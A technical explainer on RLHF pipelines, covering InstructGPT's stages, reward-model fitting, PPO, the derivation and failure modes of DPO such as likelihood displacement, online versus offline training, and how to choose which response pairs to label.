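# Open Questions in RLHF Pipelines: Prompts, Response Pairs, Reward Models and the Need for Reinforcement Learning

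## The RLHF pipeline and its four unsettled choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of which of two responses to a prompt is better. Researchers first applied it to simulated robots and Atari games, then to narrow text tasks such as summarising and, starting in 2022, to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. It is now part of what developers call post-training, which covers everything they do to a model after it has learned to predict text from the web.

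RLHF suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can read two answers and pick the more helpful one.

The standard example is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the whole procedure in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their labellers preferred responses from the largest InstructGPT, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred responses from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the full-size GPT-3.

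### One prompt through the pipeline

One sample prompt in that paper is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in internet text. It might well follow this prompt with a similar request, because a page that contains one such line often contains several.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labellers write thousands of good answers to prompts, and the model trains to imitate them. OpenAI used about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test. The result is a policy, the usual term for a model in training when it is viewed as a probability distribution over responses.

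Because the policy is a distribution, sampling from it twice gives two different answers. Suppose response A offers five distinct suggestions, while response B offers the same suggestion five times in different words. If a labeller marks A as better, A is the winning response, B is the losing response, and together they form a preference pair. OpenAI had its labellers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Usually only one person ranked each set, to save money.

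The next stage uses the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. The reward model replaces the labeller in the last stage, which produces hundreds of thousands of responses, too many for a labeller to read. In that stage, the policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

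Each stage had its own set of prompts. Ouyang and colleagues give these sizes for the training data:

| Stage | Prompts | Written by labellers | Sent by customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

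### Fitting the reward model

A ranking says which response won and is silent on by how much. To get from wins to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how scores turn into choices:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one. The function $r_\theta$ is the reward model, with $\theta$ for its parameters, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the parameters that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

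$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.5 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model assigns a 73% probability to the labeller preferring A. The labeller chose A, so the loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the labeller had chosen B, the loss would have been about 1.31. With equal scores, it would have been about 0.69 for either choice.

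The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, notes in his online RLHF Book that adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged. A score of 1.5 therefore has no meaning by itself. And because every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, the loss does not tie scores on career advice to scores on French translation. OpenAI shifted its scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero.

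When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the response pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in several pairs and so drove several separate updates. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference. To test whether a reward model could predict the preferences of labellers it wasn't trained on, the team split its labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models picked the preferred response 72.4% of the time for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for the group left out.

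### Optimising the policy

The obvious next move would be to train the policy for the highest score it can get. The trouble is that the reward model is only a fitted approximation, reliable (at best) on text like the text it trained on. A policy that travels far enough will find strange responses that score well and read badly, a failure known as over-optimisation. The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving:

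$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the SFT model. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts from $D$ and responses sampled from the policy. The logarithm measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. Its average over the policy's responses is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

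InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02, which sounds negligible. At that price, a response pays one full point of reward when its log-ratio reaches 50. Spread over a 200-token answer, that is 0.25 per token, or each token about 28% more probable than before. So the penalty leaves room for a steady lean across the whole answer, and a large rewrite still has to earn its cost in score. (OpenAI's final models also had a third term in the objective, which rewarded the policy for still predicting ordinary web text. Without it, scores on some public benchmarks fell.)

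The algorithm that did the maximising was PPO, proximal policy optimisation. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for control problems such as walking robots. With InstructGPT's settings, one round goes as follows:

1. Draw 512 prompts and sample a response to each from the current policy.
2. Score each finished response with the reward model, and subtract the KL penalty token by token.
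3. For every token, estimate the advantage: how much better the result was than a further network, the value network, had predicted at that point in the response.
4. Make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, but only by a limited amount.
5. Throw the responses away and start again with the updated policy.

The limit in step 4 is PPO's distinctive part. For each token, the algorithm maximises

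$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage, $\rho$ is the token's probability now divided by its probability at the time of sampling, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. Raising it to 0.12 pays; raising it further earns nothing more in this round. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose. If an update has pushed a good token's probability down by mistake, the clip does not apply, and the full correction goes through.

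InstructGPT's training ran for about 256,000 responses, so roughly 500 such rounds, with each prompt coming up about eight times.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best fixed KL penalty averaged 0.72, and using neither averaged −0.39 because of a very low score on one task. This is good evidence about small networks learning to move from scratch, but a language model already answers tolerably well after SFT, and it is not obvious that it needs the same protection. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the clipped formula as standard background.

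PPO is considered cumbersome largely because it uses four networks. The policy writes the responses, the reference policy supplies the probabilities for the penalty, the reward model scores the responses and the value network predicts the score. For the largest InstructGPT model, two of these networks had 175 billion parameters and two had 6 billion. The policy and the value network are also being trained, so they need extra memory for gradients and the optimiser's running averages. OpenAI kept the reward model at 6 billion parameters partly because a 175-billion-parameter one trained less stably and partly because it would have needed more compute.

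The reinforcement learning run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, more than the 4.9 for SFT but far less than the 3,640 for GPT-3 itself. However, reinforcement learning is complicated to implement, which makes simpler methods appealing. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) removes the value network and compares each response with others to the same prompt. DPO (direct preference optimisation) also removes the separate reward model and trains the policy on the preference pairs with a classification loss.

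### On-policy and online

Arguments about these methods lean on two distinctions that people often run together.

On-policy responses come from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy responses come from any other source, such as another model, a person, or an older version of the same model. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) describes each iteration of PPO as collecting data by running the current policy, which makes PPO an on-policy algorithm.

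Online training gathers new responses and scores as it runs, whereas offline training uses a fixed dataset. This distinction is separate from whether the data are on-policy. For example, running DPO on pairs sampled from the SFT model and labeled once is offline training, but the data are on-policy for the first update and become slightly less so with each later one. Training that keeps collecting fresh responses from a stronger model is online but off-policy.

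InstructGPT was only partly online. Its policy trained on its own responses, with new scores every round, but those scores were based on older human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues say that the cycle can be repeated indefinitely by collecting new comparisons on the best current policy, but that most of their comparisons came from SFT models and only some from PPO models. The reward model was therefore scoring text from a policy that had changed since labellers made most of their comparisons.

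### The four choices

*Where should the prompts come from?* Customers seldom sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, so OpenAI had labellers write the first prompts. The labellers invented some and based others on uses that people had named when applying for access. OpenAI then put an early model trained on those prompts on a public test page, and its users supplied most of the rest. OpenAI removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 prompts from any one user.

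Some evidence suggests that the source of the prompts mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public compilations of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both models did slightly worse than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts. The public sets lean towards tasks with checkable answers, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. But the test prompts came from the same stream of customers as OpenAI's training prompts, which favoured the SFT model. A cautious conclusion is that prompts should resemble the intended use.

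*How should one obtain the winning and losing responses?* OpenAI sampled both from its own models. One could also take them from two different models, have an expert improve a bad answer, or draw many samples and keep the best and the worst. It may matter whether the policy would ever write the losing response, since otherwise the pair trains the policy to avoid a mistake it would not have made.

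*How should one train the reward model?* The open choices are its size, its starting point, its training data, and whether it should output a single number at all. OpenAI arrived at some of its settings by accident. For example, its final reward model started from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public datasets, "mostly for historical reasons", and other starting points worked about as well.

Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that PPO-style reinforcement learning is needed. They named simpler alternatives to try, including just imitating a subset of the compared responses.

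A year later, outsiders understood RLHF little better. In mid-2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *How RLHF actually works* that until the week before, his answer to why it worked had been "no one knows". In his account, the reward model has to cover every kind of text the finished model should handle, including basic questions, and the reinforcement learning prompts have to cover exactly what the reward model covers. In the career example, if the reward model was never trained on career advice, its scores for the five ideas are guesswork, and PPO will optimise for those scores. If the labellers did compare career advice but no such prompt appears in the last stage, much of their work is wasted.

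Lambert thought this need for matching best explained why so few open RLHF models existed. For reward modelling he counted "quite literally maybe zero good" open-source options. Public data were also limited. Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless dialogues was among the largest resources, and he doubted that preference data gathered through open chat services would train great models. Companies that sold labelling had long backlogs. For harmful requests, he described a shortcut of pairing each compliant response with a stock refusal and labelling the refusal as preferred, but he was unsure how far this could be automated. On the last of the four questions, he noted that reinforcement learning had looked unimpressive compared with best-of-n sampling (draw n responses, keep the one the reward model scores highest) in WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions using a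 browser. He was hopeful about DPO, then very new, at smaller scales.

The Interconnects post is one practitioner's reading of the literature, checked informally with a couple of people at the leading companies. It reports no experiment of its own, and the two matching conditions are best taken as hypotheses. Some of the uncertainty remains. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describes best practices for reward models as "not strongly established".

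Several kinds of evidence bear on the four choices. A proof can show that two methods must reach the same policy, but only under assumptions that real data often violate. Measurements of people and models as judges show how much noise and bias goes into the labels, which limits what any later stage can recover. Controlled experiments change one choice and hold the rest fixed, so they come closest to showing cause, though they usually use smaller models and rely on another model to judge success. Published recipes show what developers kept at full scale, but they change many things at once and rarely report what failed. Live traffic shows how actual users respond, which is closest to what developers care about, although a response people like may still be wrong.

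## Theory: when training without reinforcement learning gives the same result

The argument for dropping reinforcement learning rests on a formula that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived in *Direct Preference Optimization* for the policy that PPO searches for. They built DPO on this formula, and in their own tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did about as well as PPO or better. Researchers accept the derivation but disagree about its assumptions and about what happens in a real training run when some of them fail.

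### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take a single prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. Dividing the RLHF objective (average reward minus the KL penalty) by $-\beta$ and moving the reward inside the logarithm turns it into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

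The bottom of the fraction is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its own total fixes this:

$$Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

No choice of policy changes $Z(x)$, so the division has no effect on which policy is best. What remains to minimise is the KL divergence between the policy and a fixed distribution, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two match. The best policy is therefore

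$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy's probability for each response is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose that the two career answers from earlier, with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, were the only possible responses and that the reference policy gave them equal probability. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives the first answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the first answer about 22,000 times as often as the second.

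This formula is no use for training as it stands, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{940}$ responses of 200 tokens. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

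The intractable term now depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Now put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown best policy, and write $u(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for its log-ratio. The DPO loss for one pair is then

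$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, u(y_w) - \beta\, u(y_l)\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss with $\beta$ times a log-ratio in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this product the implicit reward. The gradient has one term that raises the winning response's log-probability and another that lowers the losing response's. Both terms share a weight that is larger when the losing response has the higher implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight. The two terms can interfere with each other, so the winning response does not always become more likely.

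### What the proof assumes

DPO and the two-stage route (fit a reward model, then optimise against it) share an optimum under these conditions:

1. A single reward function explains the labels through the Bradley–Terry model.
2. The coefficient $\beta$ is above zero, and the reference policy gives every response some probability.
3. The policy network can represent the best policy. The derivation searches over all possible distributions, and a real network can express only some of them.
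4. The reward model can express exactly the reward functions that the policy's log-ratios can express.
5. Both procedures reach the exact optimum of their objectives.
6. The pairs determine the reward of every response, up to a constant for each prompt. Otherwise there are many optima, and the two routes may settle on different ones.

The Bradley–Terry assumption is the easiest to challenge. Majorities of labellers can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the model is unreasonable for labels pooled from many people. But the usual reward model relies on the same assumption, so its failure undermines training both with and without reinforcement learning. Any reason to prefer reinforcement learning must therefore come from the other conditions.

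### The same loss with a less likely winner

The DPO loss depends on the gap between two log-ratios and on nothing else. With $\beta = 0.1$, two very different updates look identical to it:

| | Change in winner's log-probability | Change in loser's log-probability | $\beta$ × gap | Loss | Winner compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | Unchanged |
| First update | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 7.4 times as likely |
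| Second update | −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 1/55 as likely |

Suppose each response starts with a 10% probability. (Real responses of any substantial length have far smaller probabilities, but the ratios work the same way.) The first update gives the winner 74% and the loser 0.5%. The second gives them 0.18% and about 0.001%, which moves nearly 20% of the total probability to responses that no labeller compared.

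Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the winning responses falls even as the training loss falls. Several groups had already noticed this and blamed limited model capacity, long responses or the initial SFT stage. Razin and colleagues reproduced it with a single training prompt and one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Displacement can also be harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more likely were variants such as lowercase "yes".

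Their explanation is geometric. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores a possible next token by the inner product of that vector with its internal representation of the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the representation in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector. The subtraction removes whatever the two vectors have in common, and the remainder may point towards words that have little to do with "No", or that mean the opposite. The more alike the two responses are, the less of the preferred one remains. The proof assumes that the internal representations can be adjusted freely, which isn't true of real models, so the explanation needs to be tested on them.

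For longer responses, the analysis yields a score that developers can compute before training. Write $S_w$ and $S_l$ for the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the winning and losing responses. The centred hidden embedding similarity is then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l \rangle - \lVert S_w \rVert^2$$

Razin and colleagues sorted pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, on every model they tried. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, was not a useful predictor.

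The most worrying result came from safety training. The team sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and ran DPO. The model's refusal rate on its own training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses had been refusals, so most of the training lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and some of the lost probability went to compliant responses. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15% had a similar effect, but with more than that, refusal rates fell again.

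This matters for how to obtain winning and losing responses. These pairs were on-policy at the start of training, but that didn't protect the model. Sampling twice from a model that already behaves fairly well often produces two near-identical answers.

Winning responses can also become less likely when training is working, however. If the best response is missing from the data, a policy that learns correctly should lower the probability of both responses in a pair. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, built a small simulation with 100 responses, each described by 16 numbers that determine its reward. The data compared only the first 50, and the best response was in the other half. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning made the winning responses in the data less likely and the unseen best response more likely. When the team removed the shared features,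 so that information about one response no longer helped predict the reward of another, DPO still moved probability to unseen responses, but regardless of their quality. A developer can't distinguish these two cases from the loss curve alone.

### Nearly certain preferences

Most preference pairs have only one label, so in the data the winner beats the loser every time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that certainty requires an infinite gap in reward. The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.47 when the log-ratios differ by 5, about 0.007 when they differ by 50, and about 0.00005 when they differ by 100. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller difference gives the same loss, but the loss still falls as the difference grows. In the limit, the loser's probability is zero for any positive $\beta$, so the term meant to keep the policy near the reference no longer does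 so.

Azar and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 and proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) gives the loss as

$$\text{loss}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}$$

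where $\tau$ sets the strength of the regularisation. With $\tau = 0.1$ the target gap is 5, and a policy that overshoots pays for it just as one that falls short does.

That keeps the gap from growing without limit, but it doesn't prevent displacement. Both updates in the table above have a gap of exactly 5, so both have an IPO loss of zero. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement when they used IPO instead of DPO. A fixed target has another drawback. If the reference policy finds the losing response 3,000 times as likely as the winner (a log-ratio of about 8), shifting the log-ratio by 5 still leaves the loser 20 times as likely, and training on that pair stops there.

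A reward model fitted to the same single labels is pushed toward the same infinite gap in scores. The algebra does not limit this gap, so in practice developers limit it by stopping training early and by clipping or normalising the scores before using them to train the policy.

### Responses outside the data

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, turned the freedom in the DPO loss into a theorem. Every policy that a reward model plus PPO can arrive at also minimises the DPO loss, but some policies that minimise the DPO loss are out of PPO's reach. Their counterexample has three possible responses and one labelled pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$:

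| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One optimum of DPO | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Optimum of PPO | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero. The loss doesn't constrain $y_3$, so DPO can give it probability even if the reference policy gives it none. PPO's best policy can't do this, because it multiplies the reference probability.

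The counterexample is weaker than it looks because it violates the second assumption on the list. Language models satisfy that assumption in practice because they give every response some probability. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.1% and splits the rest evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$, with $\beta = 0.1$. Then a reward model that scores $y_3$ just 0.84 points above $y_1$, and $y_2$ far below both, leads reinforcement learning to the same bad policy. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that reward models make such mistakes on unfamiliar text. In their toy simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, the reward model overrated some unseen responses. PPO's explicit penalty kept the policy away from them, while DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23. So reinforcement learning has some protection, but how much depends on $\beta$ and on how wrong the reward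 model is.

Song and colleagues had other objections to earlier counterexamples, which let DPO's implicit reward be very inaccurate and assume labellers who always make the same choice between two given responses. In their own counterexample, DPO can fail even though its implicit reward is nearly right on all the data. Suppose the implicit reward underrates every response the reference policy covers by 0.01 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, each of those responses ends up with about 90% of the probability it should have, and the remaining 10% or so must go to other responses. If any of it goes to a response that the reference policy never gives, the KL divergence is infinite.

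Their general result concerns coverage, meaning how well the responses in the data represent those the trained policy might produce. They measure it by the largest ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ that can occur, assuming that the reference policy supplied the data. Let $J$ be the true objective (real reward minus the KL penalty), $\pi^*$ the policy that maximises it, and $\varepsilon$ the average squared error of the learned reward on the data. Then

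$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{all}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RL}}) = O\big(C_{\text{near}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

$C_{\text{all}}$ is the largest ratio over all policies. $C_{\text{near}}$ is the largest ratio over policies within a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference, where $R$ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. Reinforcement learning stays inside that region because it measures the penalty on the policy's own samples, and a bounded reward can offset only a limited penalty. DPO applies its penalty only at the responses in the dataset.

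Since $C_{\text{near}}$ can never exceed $C_{\text{all}}$, the guarantee for reinforcement learning is at least as good. But for a language model, both guarantees are too loose to be numerically useful. $C_{\text{all}}$ is at least as large as the number of possible responses, so at least $10^{940}$ for 200-token answers. For $C_{\text{near}}$, scores between −5 and 5 and a $\beta$ of 0.1 allow a KL divergence of 100. A policy that always gives one particular 200-token answer falls within that limit if the reference policy gave its tokens a typical probability of 61%, which is not unusual. The ratio for that policy is about $10^{43}$. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this constant can be exponentially large, and that reinforcement learning would fail on their counterexample if the reward model could give unlimited scores. The theorem is best read as identifying a mechanism that experiments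 can test.

To test whether the missing KL penalty hurts DPO, the researchers used a hybrid method called HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on the labelled pairs and adds a KL penalty measured on fresh, unlabelled samples from the policy. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO cut the KL divergence from DPO's 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. The missing penalty therefore accounts for some of DPO's weaker performance. HyPO still scored below published PPO results, and the researchers suggested that a separate reward model might generalise better.

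### When judging is easier to learn than generating

Swamy and colleagues, a group that overlaps with Song's, took up that suggestion. They first proved that fitting a reward model and optimising against it gives the same policy as maximising the likelihood of the labels directly, provided the reward model and the policy can express the same reward functions and both routes optimise exactly. This holds even if there are few pairs and they cover the responses badly. The version with a reference policy also requires that the network can represent the optimum. Song's separation doesn't contradict this result, because Song and colleagues bound the reward model's scores but not DPO's implicit reward, so the two methods search different sets of reward functions.

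Sampling new responses doesn't obviously help either. The reward model labels them, and all its information about human preferences comes from the original pairs. Training it on those pairs can lose some of that information but can't add any.

The team then ran a comparison that should, in theory, have ended in a tie. They trained models from the open Pythia family on the same Reddit summarisation task, using DPO in both arms. The offline arm trained on the human-labelled pairs. In the online arm, a reward model trained on those same pairs ranked 25 fresh samples for each prompt, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Both arms started from the same SFT model and used the same hyperparameters and number of updates. The online arm won by 10 to 12 percentage points, with GPT-4o as judge, and its lead stayed about the same when the team reduced the training data. A round of online training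 also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any new human labels.

The team also tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the online arm barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. The evidence was mixed on a second idea, that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. When every training pair came from the SFT model, with GPT-4o picking the winners, online training that started from the SFT model only matched offline DPO, as expected when the reward model is just relabelling the same kind of samples. But a round of online training on top of the offline DPO model still helped, which the second idea doesn't predict. In its favour, ordinary reward models predicted held-out labels better than the implicit rewards of policies trained on the same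 pairs from the same starting point.

Their preferred explanation is that judging is easier to learn than generating. Checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas producing one requires knowing the right turn at every junction. Likewise, a policy's score for the next token has to account for every way the response might continue, while a reward model scores only the finished text. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model will find a simple rule that fits the labels. Reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple rule, a much smaller set than DPO has to search. On this account, DPO could do equally well if its search were restricted to the same set, but there is no obvious way to do that without fitting the reward model first.

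If the account is right, the advantage should disappear where judging is no easier than generating. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. On two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, online training gained about 1 point. In the other case, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written reference summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. To judge by this metric, a model would have to have learned the reference summary, in which case it could also write it out. Online training gained nothing, although another pass of offline DPO still helped slightly, so there was room to improve.

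These are good tests, but each result has another explanation. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset covers them much better, and the coverage argument also predicts a smaller gap. Coverage doesn't explain the ROUGE-L result as easily, because those summaries were of normal length. A poor reward model would explain it, since the model had no access to the reference texts and ranking samples with an inaccurate reward model doesn't help. The reward model also had an extra output layer and scored whole responses, while DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens. The two may therefore not have been equivalent in the sense the theorem requires, which would make a gap between them less surprising.

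If the two routes search the same functions and optimise exactly, reinforcement learning can gain only when judging is the easier task. But bounded rewards and a penalty measured on fresh samples can also give it an advantage, and Swamy and colleagues don't claim to have excluded these possibilities.

The experiment also does not show a need for PPO, because the online arm used a reward model and fresh samples but optimised with DPO. The result supports training a separate judge and using it to label the policy's current output. The team expects a larger advantage on long conversations and on tasks that require many steps of planning. The coverage argument implies the same, since longer responses are harder to cover, so confirming that prediction would not settle which explanation is right.

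## Theory: which comparisons to label and what a reward model must get right

The arguments for and against DPO take the labelled pairs as given. In practice, someone has to decide which pairs to label. Sampling another response takes very little compute, but each comparison takes up a labeller's time.

### Spending a labelling budget

Developers usually sample two or a few responses per prompt from the SFT model and have people compare them. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating a larger pool of responses and labelling only the most informative pairs. Eight responses to a prompt give 28 possible pairs. The method chooses all the pairs before any are labelled, which suits developers who send comparisons to labellers in large batches.

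To measure how informative a pair $e$ is, they use a vector $g_e$, which records how the gap in DPO's implicit reward between the two responses would change if each parameter of the model changed slightly. For two near-identical responses, this vector is close to zero, and the label teaches the model almost nothing. A design $D$ gives each pair a probability of being labelled, and its information matrix is the average

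$$\Sigma_D = \mathbb{E}_{e \sim D}\big[g_e\, g_e^{\top}\big]$$

In words, the matrix measures how firmly the chosen comparisons pin down each direction in which the parameters could move. Some directions matter more than others, so a second matrix, $I$, measures how much the best policy's behaviour would change in each of them. The best design minimises

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(I\, \Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big)$$

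where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries and $\dagger$ marks an inverse that leaves out directions that no comparison could reveal.

Suppose responses differ only in tone and detail, and each comparison is informative about one or the other. If a mistake about tone matters nine times as much as an equal mistake about detail, splitting the labels evenly gives $9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20$. Using three quarters of them on tone gives $9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16$, the lowest possible value. Using them all on tone makes the second term infinite, because the model never learns anything about detail.

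Han and colleagues prove two bounds on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one. With $n$ labels, once $n$ is large enough, DPO's shortfall is at most a constant times the trace divided by $n$. Averaged over a range of possible true rewards, no other method using labels from the same design can have a shortfall below a smaller constant times the same quantity. So, apart from constant factors, the choice of pairs affects the achievable shortfall only through the trace. In the example, the better split needs a fifth fewer labels for the same guarantee. But the constants could be enormous for a language model, because they depend on the smallest probability that the policy can give a response.

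The ideal design also depends on the best policy, which is not yet known. The method uses the SFT model instead, and the proof bounds how much worse this makes the result by a factor that depends on how far apart the two models are. Like the derivation of DPO, the bounds assume Bradley–Terry labels and a network that can represent the best policy. They also require the DPO loss to have a unique global minimum, which is hard to defend for a large network. The language-model experiments replace $g_e$, which would have billions of entries, with the difference between the SFT model's internal representations of the two responses.

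In simulations with a known reward, the substitute design did nearly as well as the ideal one. Choosing responses in proportion to how often the reference policy generates them did poorly, and in the simplest simulation, extra labels barely helped. This method is close to the routine practice of sampling two responses and labelling the pair. But the simulations used a very lopsided reference policy, the case where that practice is weakest.

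The first test on a real language model used GPT-2-large and IMDb film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. In one task, the method picked 175 of 1,000 prompts, each with two responses, and the baseline took the first 175. In the other, the method picked one of 28 response pairs for each of 175 prompts, and the baseline compared the first two responses. Han and colleagues repeated the first task 30 times and the second 80 times, at seven values of $\beta$. In both tasks, the method's pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than the baseline's.

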